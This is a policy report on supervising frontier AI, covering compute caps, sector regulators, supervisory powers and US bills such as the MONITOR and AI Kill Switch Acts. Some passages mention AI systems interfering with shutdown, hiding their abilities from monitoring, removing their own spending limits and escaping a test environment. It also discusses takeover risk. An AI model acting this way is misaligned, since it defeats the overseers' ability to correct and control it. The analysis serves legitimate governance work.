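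None of this is law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to work with the legislature from January 2027 to put the recommendations into effect. Hashim and colleagues see the states as the best hope for fast action. They cite some estimates that self-improving AI could arrive as early as summer 2027. A state law could in principle be in force by then, but most of the SAFE AI Act could not. In a separate report, *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and others also say that California needs to respond to self-improvement.

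### How a cap on research computing would work

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht complains that people who want to "pace" AI rarely say what they mean. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives one detailed answer. Companies would regularly report how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the reports, and companies would then shift computing away from research that makes models more capable.

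In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for research on capabilities, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. After the shift, capabilities research falls to 19 per cent, while serving customers rises to 51 per cent and other research to 11 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this alone would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

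Auditors would need a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can be exact. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat anything that uses little compute as negligible. This makes an auditor's job manageable, but a company could stay below the cap and still make an important discovery. The reasoning training that greatly improved OpenAI's o1, for example, used little compute.

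Companies might also disguise their research. In a longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method of auditing would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total computing, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The cap would still force a large cut from 64 per cent.

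### Should governments limit the pace at all?

One objection is that governments would be limiting something nobody can measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's proposals for federal rules. It found no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and noted that OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would evaluate. As a precedent, it cited the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report.

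This objection is strong against a cap on capability but weaker against a cap on computing, because companies already have to track their computing to run their data centres. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research requires verified reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Governments could require these reports before deciding on a cap. Even without a cap, the reports would let a supervisor see what share of computing went into research and how fast that share was changing.

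A slowdown would also delay benefits. If next year's models would help doctors find a new treatment, some patients would suffer or die waiting for it. Supporters reply that a cap on research leaves existing models on sale and frees computing power to serve customers. That would reduce the harm from delay but not remove it, because more copies of today's model may not do what a better one could. The case for a cap depends on how likely and how serious the danger is. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up AI or whether it will cause severe risks. They recommend preparing now.

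A poll cited by josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slow. But josefely also explains that a country that slowed down alone would probably fail to slow AI as a whole, because its rivals could keep going and overtake it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker US models to copy through distillation and less advanced methods to steal. This is convincing for companies that depend heavily on American work, but much less so for those that make their own discoveries. The US lead would probably shrink, and the government would have to decide how much of it to give up. A law could require officials to review the limits whenever a foreign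 model came within a stated distance of the best American one.

Developers of open-weight models complain instead that California's proposed standards would apply to all AI developers, even small teams that give their models away and have no sales to pay for monitors and audits. Toh and Jain write that if such teams gave up, the public could lose, among other things, models that run privately on a person's own computer, versions for neglected languages, and research that outsiders can repeat.

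A supervisor could avoid most of this harm by limiting the pace of research only at companies with enough computing to affect it. Small developers would keep their basic duties. Toh and Jain would let less capable models remain open but would not allow the release of open weights at the frontier. They cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. A supervisor would have to decide whether to move a model to a higher level before the developer published its weights, because nobody could make people who had already downloaded it follow the new rules.

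## Who supervises AI at work in banks, medicine and transport?

An AI supervisor who sets a level for every use of a model will soon lack the expertise she needs. She may know whether a model deceives its testers, but not how many honest payments a bank should delay to catch one fraud, or how a robotaxi should behave at a lane closure. Bank examiners and transport officials know these things and already have powers over the companies that use the models. But when a company rents its model from a developer, these regulators usually cannot find out how the developer trained it, what changed last week or whether other customers have had similar problems.

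### One bad update, two supervisors

Suppose a bank rents a frontier model and builds an agent on it to screen payments. The agent holds any payment that looks fraudulent and sends the rest without a person's approval. On a normal day it holds 200 of 200,000 payments. One Friday the model's developer updates the model, and the agent holds 3,000, including a factory's wages. It also sends a fraudster 40 payments that the old version would have caught.

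The bank must answer to its customers and its own supervisor, whoever made the model. The developer answers to the bank mainly through their contract, and to an AI supervisor only for what the AI laws cover, which may not include this failure. For example, California's duty to report incidents would probably not cover some missing wages.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
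| Payment records and complaints | The bank | Which decisions were wrong and what they cost |
| The agent's instructions, permissions and activity logs | The bank, or the firm that built the agent for it | Whether someone at the bank changed the agent that week |
| Model versions and training records | The developer | What the Friday update altered |
| Test results and other customers' complaints | The developer | Whether other banks have the same fault |

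An update to an AI model could cause a bank's agent to fail overnight. A bank examiner would see the failure, although nobody at the bank had changed the agent, while an AI supervisor might see that the update raised the model's score on every test she uses. In the US, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 partly bridges this gap by letting federal bank regulators examine firms that perform certain services for banks, such as bookkeeping. The Act fits a company that processes one bank's payments better than a developer that rents the same general model to millions of customers.

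The developer could help explain the failure without handing over the model's weights. It would have to disclose which version answered each request, what changed on Friday, how it tested the change and whether other customers had reported similar errors. If it kept the old version running, the bank could test Friday's payments on both versions. If the old version held about 200 payments and the new one held 3,000 under the same instructions, the update would be the likely cause. Other customers' complaints may be confidential, but the developer could give supervisors the number of complaints from each industry without naming anyone.

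### Banks validate their models and keep watching them

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced model guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to validate a model, normally before they first use it. Staff examine its design, assumptions and data, then compare its outputs with what happened. They keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The people who challenge a model should be expert and independent, with enough standing in the bank to force a change.

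Comparing the payments agent's decisions with what later happened is hard because the bank may never learn that the agent held a legitimate payment unless the customer complains. Victims usually do report the frauds it lets through. Staff could investigate a random sample of held payments to estimate how many were legitimate. Monitoring would have revealed part of Friday's failure within hours, because the number of held payments rose fifteenfold, but the 40 fraudulent payments would have been much harder to spot among the 197,000 that the agent sent.

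A bank is still responsible for this work when it rents a model. According to the guidance, good practice includes understanding the model's design and development data, even though a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. A bank can test a frontier model's answers, but it has little chance of learning what the developer trained the model on.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaced a conventional fraud score with the agent, the decision would be harder to check and the guidance would no longer cover it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to such tools, and that the regulators plan to request information about how banks use them.

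The guidance reasonably excludes agents from the first part of validation, since nobody can check the assumptions in billions of weights as they would check a formula. There was less reason to exclude them from the rest, because a bank can count an agent's mistakes and watch for sudden changes whatever kind of model it uses. The guidance has limited force because it mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners cannot criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

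Regulators had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a separate framework for examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence" in work such as payments and fraud detection, with sections on human control, suppliers, testing and records for auditors.

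State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State attorneys general also want Congress to act. Pape (2026) contrasts their appeal in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* with the federal agencies' decision to leave AI agents out of their guidance.

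### Medical software can get approval for future changes

A company that sells medical software in the United States may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it significantly changes the software. Developers can improve AI software every few months, so the FDA lets companies seek approval for some changes in advance by submitting a plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to write one. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects.

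If the FDA approves the plan along with the product, the company can make those changes without a new application for each. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might allow the company to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version, provided that it still found at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a set of scans reserved for testing. If the software were approved only for adults, the company would need to go back to the FDA before extending its use to children.

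A bank supervisor could use the same method for the payments agent. A new version might replace the old one only if, when tested on a set of past payments, it caught at least as many known frauds and held up no more legitimate payments. Friday's update would probably have failed this test, and the supervisor would not have had to review it herself.

But the plan works only if the company controls the changes. If medical software runs on a rented model, the developer might alter the model whenever it chooses. The FDA could ask the software company to show that its contract guarantees notice of updates and the right to stay on a tested version. Some medical uses may fall outside this process, since a general chatbot that a doctor consults for a second opinion may not count as a medical device.

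### Driverless cars earn their permits in stages

California approves driverless cars in stages. Under rules from April 2026, a company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and then applies to run a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must complete 50,000 test miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and write a safety case. It must also report system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic.

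Since July, California police have also been able to report an autonomous vehicle's traffic violations by issuing a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) shares the work with other regulators. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a passenger safety plan from Waymo, Google's sister company, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The DMV had already approved a new vehicle and a larger service area for the company. A federal agency handles vehicle recalls.

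#### Waymo loses the freeways

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2023 Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. Until this year the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit when its service went wrong, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash.

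The April rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet, hours, roads or area, or require a person in the car. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the DMV used the April rules to bar Waymo's driverless freeway service, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety".

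The DMV's order barred Waymo's cars from California freeways, but they kept carrying passengers on city streets. The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said that the construction-site incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway service in its other markets too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

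The DMV had tried milder measures first. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the agency imposed restrictions after Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes a recall in June for the same fault, after a company committee reviewed six such events in Phoenix in April. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. When the problem returned in November, the DMV had good evidence that the earlier fixes had not lasted.

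Waymo reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, or 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. It adjusts the human rate upwards because police never hear about many crashes. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put Waymo's crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

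The human crash rates in Waymo's figures leave out freeways, so the figures do not show that the DMV was wrong. Cars with a good average record can also have a rare fault that endangers a road crew. But the ban will lead some passengers to drive themselves, and if Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways too, a few of those passengers will have crashes they would otherwise have avoided. The DMV should ask for a comparison on freeways alone, with construction zones counted separately, before it decides how long to keep the restriction.

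### When many firms rent the same model

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Because the cars shared software, they could all have trouble with the same unusual event at once. The April rules require companies to report whether several of their cars got stuck at the same time. Banks that rent the same model could similarly fail together.

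If 20 banks each use a payment agent with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any month, and the failures are independent, the chance that five or more agents fail in the same month is about one in 730,000. If all 20 agents run on one rented model and every failure comes from that model, the chance that all 20 fail together is one in 100. An examiner looking at only one bank would find a 1 per cent risk in both cases.

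Even if the model works properly, AI agents at many banks that share it could interpret bad news in the same way and sell the same asset, pushing its price down further. Sharing a model has advantages, since a developer with many customers can afford better tests and can fix a fault for all of them at once. A bad update can also spread to all of them at once, but developers could reduce that danger by sending each update to a few banks first.

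The Federal Reserve's guidance advises each bank to consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. A bank can do this for its own models, but it cannot see which ones its competitors rent. Financial authorities have begun to look across firms:

- In 2025 the European Central Bank held workshops with more than a dozen banks on their use of AI for credit scoring and fraud detection.
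- The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, published a report in October 2025 on monitoring AI in finance, including firms' dependence on a few suppliers. It found that many authorities were at an early stage and lacked data.
- In October 2026 US and other banking regulators faced growing worries about stability. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people who said that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

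The Federal Reserve's new limits on reviews across several large banks may make such comparisons harder.

Europe has gone furthest in supervising the suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets EU financial authorities designate technology companies as critical to finance. One authority leads the oversight of each company and can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank used Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, the overseer could inspect Amazon's service but not how Anthropic trained the model.

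Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers. The committee also wanted regulators to run stress tests that simulate AI failures affecting the financial system. Such a test could switch off one widely used model for a day to show which banks could still make payments. It should also include the backup models, because two developers may rely on the same cloud company.

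### Joining the two kinds of supervisor

After the bad Friday update, the bank supervisor and the AI supervisor would first have to decide who takes charge. Naming a lead authority in advance settles this and gives the bank one office to call. The bank supervisor is the natural lead when customers lose money, while the AI supervisor should lead if the model may have deceived people or escaped its controls. But the lead may recognize only the kinds of problem it already knows. A bank examiner, for example, might treat an agent that hid its mistakes as an ordinary computer fault.

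Sharing findings would cost less and could happen every week. The AI supervisor could test a model once and send the results to the regulators of banks, medicine and transport, who would report back any failures. US bank regulators already do something similar with large loans that several banks share, reviewing each loan once for all the banks. A general test would not show whether a particular bank had set up its agent badly, so each bank would still have to validate its own system. The law would also have to permit the exchange, because much of what bank examiners learn is confidential.

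In a joint examination, staff from both supervisors would visit the bank and the developer together. They could run Friday's payments through both versions of the model and trace a wrong decision from start to finish. These examinations would need many experts, who are scarce, so supervisors should reserve them for serious failures and for models that many firms depend on. Europe's law on critical suppliers already combines a lead overseer with joint teams from several authorities.

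Having several supervisors can also cause confusion. A euro-area bank that used the same model to screen payments for fraud and score loan applicants could answer to the European Central Bank for its soundness, a national authority for its compliance with the AI Act and a data protection authority for its use of customers' information. The AI Office would supervise the model's developer. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from that category, so the two uses would fall under different rules. The bank might have to explain the same model several times and then receive conflicting instructions.

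The Act reduces this overlap by normally having the national financial supervisor enforce its high-risk rules on banks, though a country may choose a different authority as long as the authorities coordinate. It also lets banks meet some duties through controls that banking law already requires. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported finding no significant contradictions between the Act and EU banking law, but two officials can still interpret the same text differently. Each bank should have one named lead for its AI systems and be able to send the same documents to every authority.

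All of these arrangements depend on knowing which agent did what. The record of each payment decision should identify the agent, the model version, the company that ran it, the customer it acted for and the permission it used. If one agent passed work to another, the record should show the whole chain. Finance already has a similar way to identify companies. After the 2008 crisis, regulators promoted the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code, because they had struggled to tell which firms had dealt with one another.

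Companies have started to build parts of such a system. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a shopper digitally signs a statement of what an agent may buy, and a merchant or bank can check it. This could help settle who authorised a purchase, but it would not explain why the bank's own agent held a factory's wages. A thief who stole an agent's credentials could also leave a genuine-looking record. To protect customers' privacy, the bank should keep the records, and supervisors should open individual ones only to investigate a failure.

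## What should a supervisor be able to order, and on what evidence?

Once a supervisor knows what went wrong with an agent, or what could go wrong with one a developer is about to sell, she has to decide how to respond. She might only advise the engineers, or she might order the company to take the model off the market. A mistaken order can seriously harm the company and its customers, so she should need stronger evidence for orders that would do more harm if she were wrong.

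### Eight powers, from mild to severe

| Power | Evidence that would justify it | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A concern she can explain | Same day | None, since the company can ignore it |
| Request for more tests | A question that existing results leave open | Days | To a senior official, on grounds of cost |
| Required correction | A fault that someone else can reproduce | Weeks, with a deadline | Review inside the agency before the deadline |
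| Fine | Proof that the company broke a duty | Months | Full court hearing before the company pays |
| Limit on use | A test or incident that points to one use or group of users | Days | Quick review while the limit applies |
| Delay of release | A credible route to serious harm that more time could close or rule out | Before launch, for a fixed period | Court hearing within two weeks, while the delay continues |
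| Suspension | Strong signs that serious harm is happening or close | Hours | Agency review within days, then a court |
| Withdrawal | Strong evidence that nothing milder would work | Months, after a suspension if necessary | Full court hearing |

A fine needs firmer proof than a suspension, even though it is milder, because it punishes something that has already happened and officials have time to investigate. A suspension may have to start before the investigation is finished, but a quick appeal makes up for some of the missing proof.

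A supervisor may need legal authority even to request information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on AI-driven research, including estimates of the work completed without human review.

Limits on use are often the best choice for a general-purpose agent. In the imagined launch, the supervisor could bar the agent from industrial controllers but let it keep doing the same utilities' office work.

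A rough calculation shows how much evidence an order needs. It is worth giving if:

p × H × e > C

Here p is the chance of the harm if she does nothing, H is the size of the harm, e is the share of the risk that the order would remove, and C is what the order would cost the company and the public. Suppose a successful attack on waterworks would do $5 billion of damage. A three-week delay while the utilities repaired their controllers might remove 80 per cent of the risk and cost $50 million. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance of an attack were above 1.25 per cent. Withdrawing the agent for good might remove 95 per cent of the risk but cost $1 billion, so the chance would have to be above 21 per cent.

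Nobody could estimate the chance so precisely. Engineers who disagreed about whether it was 2 or 10 per cent could still agree that these figures justified a delay but not a withdrawal.

### Approval, notice or later orders

A legislature also has to decide who must prove what before a model goes on sale. It could require approval, as the United States does for new medicines. It could require only notice, as US law does for large mergers. The merging companies tell the authorities and normally wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the deal have to persuade a court. Or the legislature could let companies sell models without approval or notice and give officials power to act afterwards, as with most product recalls.

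| | Approval before release | Notice with a right to object | Orders after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case? | The developer, that the model is safe enough | The supervisor, that the release should wait | The supervisor, that the model is doing or threatening harm |
| What if she runs out of time? | The model stays off the market | The model goes on sale | The model stays on sale |
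| Most likely mistake | Holding back a safe model | Letting through a model that nobody had time to check | Acting after people get hurt |

Suppose a supervisor has three teams that each take four weeks to review a model, so they can complete 39 reviews a year. If developers submit 52 models, an approval system would leave 13 waiting at the end of the year, while a notice system would let 13 go on sale unreviewed. Developers would press for a bigger budget for the supervisor under the approval system, but would have little reason to under the notice system.

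OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules is weaker than an ordinary notice requirement. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

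A developer could also use up the time by handing over documents late. Merger law partly addresses this by extending the waiting period until the companies have answered a request for more information. An AI law could likewise start counting the time only once the supervisor has the model, the test results and the safety case, and allow her one extension if she gives written reasons.

Developers could release most frontier models after notifying a supervisor that has real power to object, because the supervisor can still restrict a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Requiring approval makes more sense for steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing a frontier model's weights or letting a model change its successor's training code. In both cases, the supervisor would need the power to give orders after release, because customers can later give an agent more access or stop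 checking its work.

### The MONITOR Act

A 2023 Senate framework, published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal, proposed a form of approval before release. Companies would have needed a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep it, they would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. A law that still used GPT-4 as its benchmark would now cover many ordinary models.

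Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill called the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, under a system overseen by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator's decisions would depend heavily on the independent verification organisations that tested the models. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would have an advantage over that approach if it set out in advance who decides, on what grounds, and how developers can challenge a refusal.

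In a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued for binding rules because unenforceable voluntary commitments would not be enough. Schiff wanted independent monitors at every company, including those that would not volunteer, but also warned against regulation that locks in monopolies. Licensing carries that risk, because a large developer can pay for verifiers and lawyers while it waits for approval, whereas a new competitor may run out of money.

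The MONITOR Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. That draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic proposed a much narrower power to block. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the conditions for blocking a model's release or use:

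- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would have to register with the department but would not need a licence, and they would have to tell it about an imminent risk within 72 hours.

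Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the critics' case against the draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so the judge would not have to give their expertise special weight. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not mention the harm of failing to block.

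The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is now. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving a court. The government's June export controls against the company rested on uncertain legal grounds. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process based on technical facts. A president can pressure a Commerce official more easily than a judge. Hashim accepts that the draft has good provisions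 on company security and deals with containment failures and automated research.

The complaint about one-sided balancing also has a partial answer, because the court would have found a risk of mass harm before it weighed the burden of an order. But judges weigh the harm on both sides before granting an ordinary injunction, and there is no good reason to name only one side's harm here.

After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino also suggested, much more vaguely, that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. Revising the wording on state laws would not address the critics' main objection to the blocking power, which is that it is too hard to use.

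### A plausible route that nobody has proved

The word "imminent" matters most when the danger is serious but uncertain. Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a trained biologist through every step but one of making a dangerous virus. Five of eight outside experts think a determined group could work out the missing step, and the other three doubt it. Nobody has tried, because the experiment would be dangerous. The experts' highest estimate is a 5 per cent chance that someone will use the model within two years to cause an outbreak that kills 2,000 people.

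On that estimate, the expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the figure in Anthropic's draft. The case also involves a biological weapon, and the harm is foreseeable because the experts have described it. But nobody knows of an actual attacker, and the laboratory work would take months. So Commerce would probably fail to show that the risk was imminent, however many people an outbreak might kill. Evidence of a real plot might later satisfy the court, but only if officials discovered the plot in time.

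The July version of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". This model could meet that definition. The difference matters more for a developer's ordinary precautions than for emergencies, because the bill's emergency alerts also concern imminent risks.

If the model needed approval before release, the developer would have to show that the missing step was a real obstacle, or that its safeguards would stop people from getting that far. It might never persuade all eight experts, and until it did, vaccine researchers would have to work without a model that could help them.

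The best response would be for the supervisor to order a delay of perhaps 60 days, based on a credible route to mass harm. The experts could investigate the missing step with harmless materials, and the developer could restrict the riskiest biology answers to approved laboratories. To extend the delay, the supervisor would have to persuade a court that the risk remained serious and that restricting those answers would not be enough. The court would need its own scientific adviser, and its hearings would have to be closed because an open trial could reveal the recipe.

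### The July bill on emergency shutdown

Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), deals with models that have already misbehaved. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company sold access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could update these definitions.

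Companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering, or shut it down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include:

- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
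- loss of control

Only the first of these requires any injury or damage. An agent that removed its own spending limit to pursue a goal nobody had given it could count as out of control even if no one had lost any money. But the Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after determining that an incident had occurred, so the model that could help make a virus would stay on sale until then. The order would also have to be proportionate.

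The bill might not have covered the break-in that preceded it, because it excludes behaviour during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials could argue that this wasn't red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, because the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But OpenAI could argue that "other structured testing" has no such condition. Congress should settle this by covering any model that escapes its test environment.

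Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and not responding would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force makes sense in an emergency, but the bill sets no deadline for the court, and a company refused without a response has no stated reasons to challenge. Requiring written reasons and a fast hearing would protect companies better without weakening the order.

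Ignoring an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That would far exceed the daily income of the smallest companies covered. But a developer with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could earn more by keeping the model running than it would pay in fines. The bill also lets the government ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry such a developer more than the fine.

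### What can an order reach?

#### A model on the developer's servers

An order works fastest when customers use a model through the developer's own servers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, late on the day the Commerce Department imposed its controls. But the company could not cut off foreigners alone, so a supervisor should find out before an emergency which groups of users or which functions a company can switch off separately. The Kill Switch Act asks officials to consider slowing the service, restricting single abilities and returning to an earlier version. A hospital that depends on the model might be able to keep working with the old version while engineers repair the new one.

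The June controls also show why an order should state what would end it. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added safeguards before the controls ended. Lutnick's standard is too vague for another developer to test its own model against. If an order instead ended once skilled attackers had tried and failed for 200 hours to get past the safeguards, the developer could run that test.

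#### A model inside the company

An order usually does less damage before release, because no customers depend on the model yet. A supervisor could stop a training run, and the developer could resume it later from a saved checkpoint. She could also cut the model's network access, take away its permission to edit code, or have the developer encrypt the model's weights.

It is harder to know whether the company has obeyed. Customers notice when a public model stops working, but outsiders cannot see whether engineers are still using a private one. To check, the supervisor would need computing records, access logs and staff on site. She would also need a law that covered the model. The Kill Switch Act covers technology that a company makes available to others, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a model used only by its own employees. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders,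 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and others asked for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment (ARI, 2026).

#### An open-weight model that people have downloaded

Officials can order a developer to take down the model's files and stop offering the model. They can also ask websites to remove copies and forbid companies to sell services based on them. These steps make the model harder for ordinary users to find, but they do not delete the copy on a criminal's computer, and the developer cannot repair that copy's safeguards with an update.

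In the earlier calculation, e is the share of the risk that an order removes. It could be 90 per cent for a model on the developer's servers. Once thousands of people have the weights, it might be 5 per cent, and the people still using the model could include those the supervisor most wanted to stop. If the order's cost stayed the same, an order that was just worth giving at a 2 per cent chance of harm would now need a 36 per cent chance.

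The supervisor therefore has to act before publication, when her evidence is weakest. She could ask the developer to offer a frontier model through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. That would delay researchers who need to study the weights and companies that want to run the model privately, and some dangers would take longer than six months to appear. But it would give attackers and testers time to reveal weaknesses while the developer could still fix them. The developer could then publish the weights if nothing serious turned up, or keep them private if the virus model's missing step proved easy.

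## How does supervision fail, and can supervisors keep up?

Supervisors can have all the powers they need and still act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023, officials were still drafting an agreement to make it fix problems, some of which they had found 16 months earlier. Some Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX airliner on the government's behalf knew of a hazard and did not tell the regulator.

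### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because new bonds pay more. Government insurance did not cover about 94 per cent of the deposits, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank announced on 8 March that it had lost $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and planned to raise new capital. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

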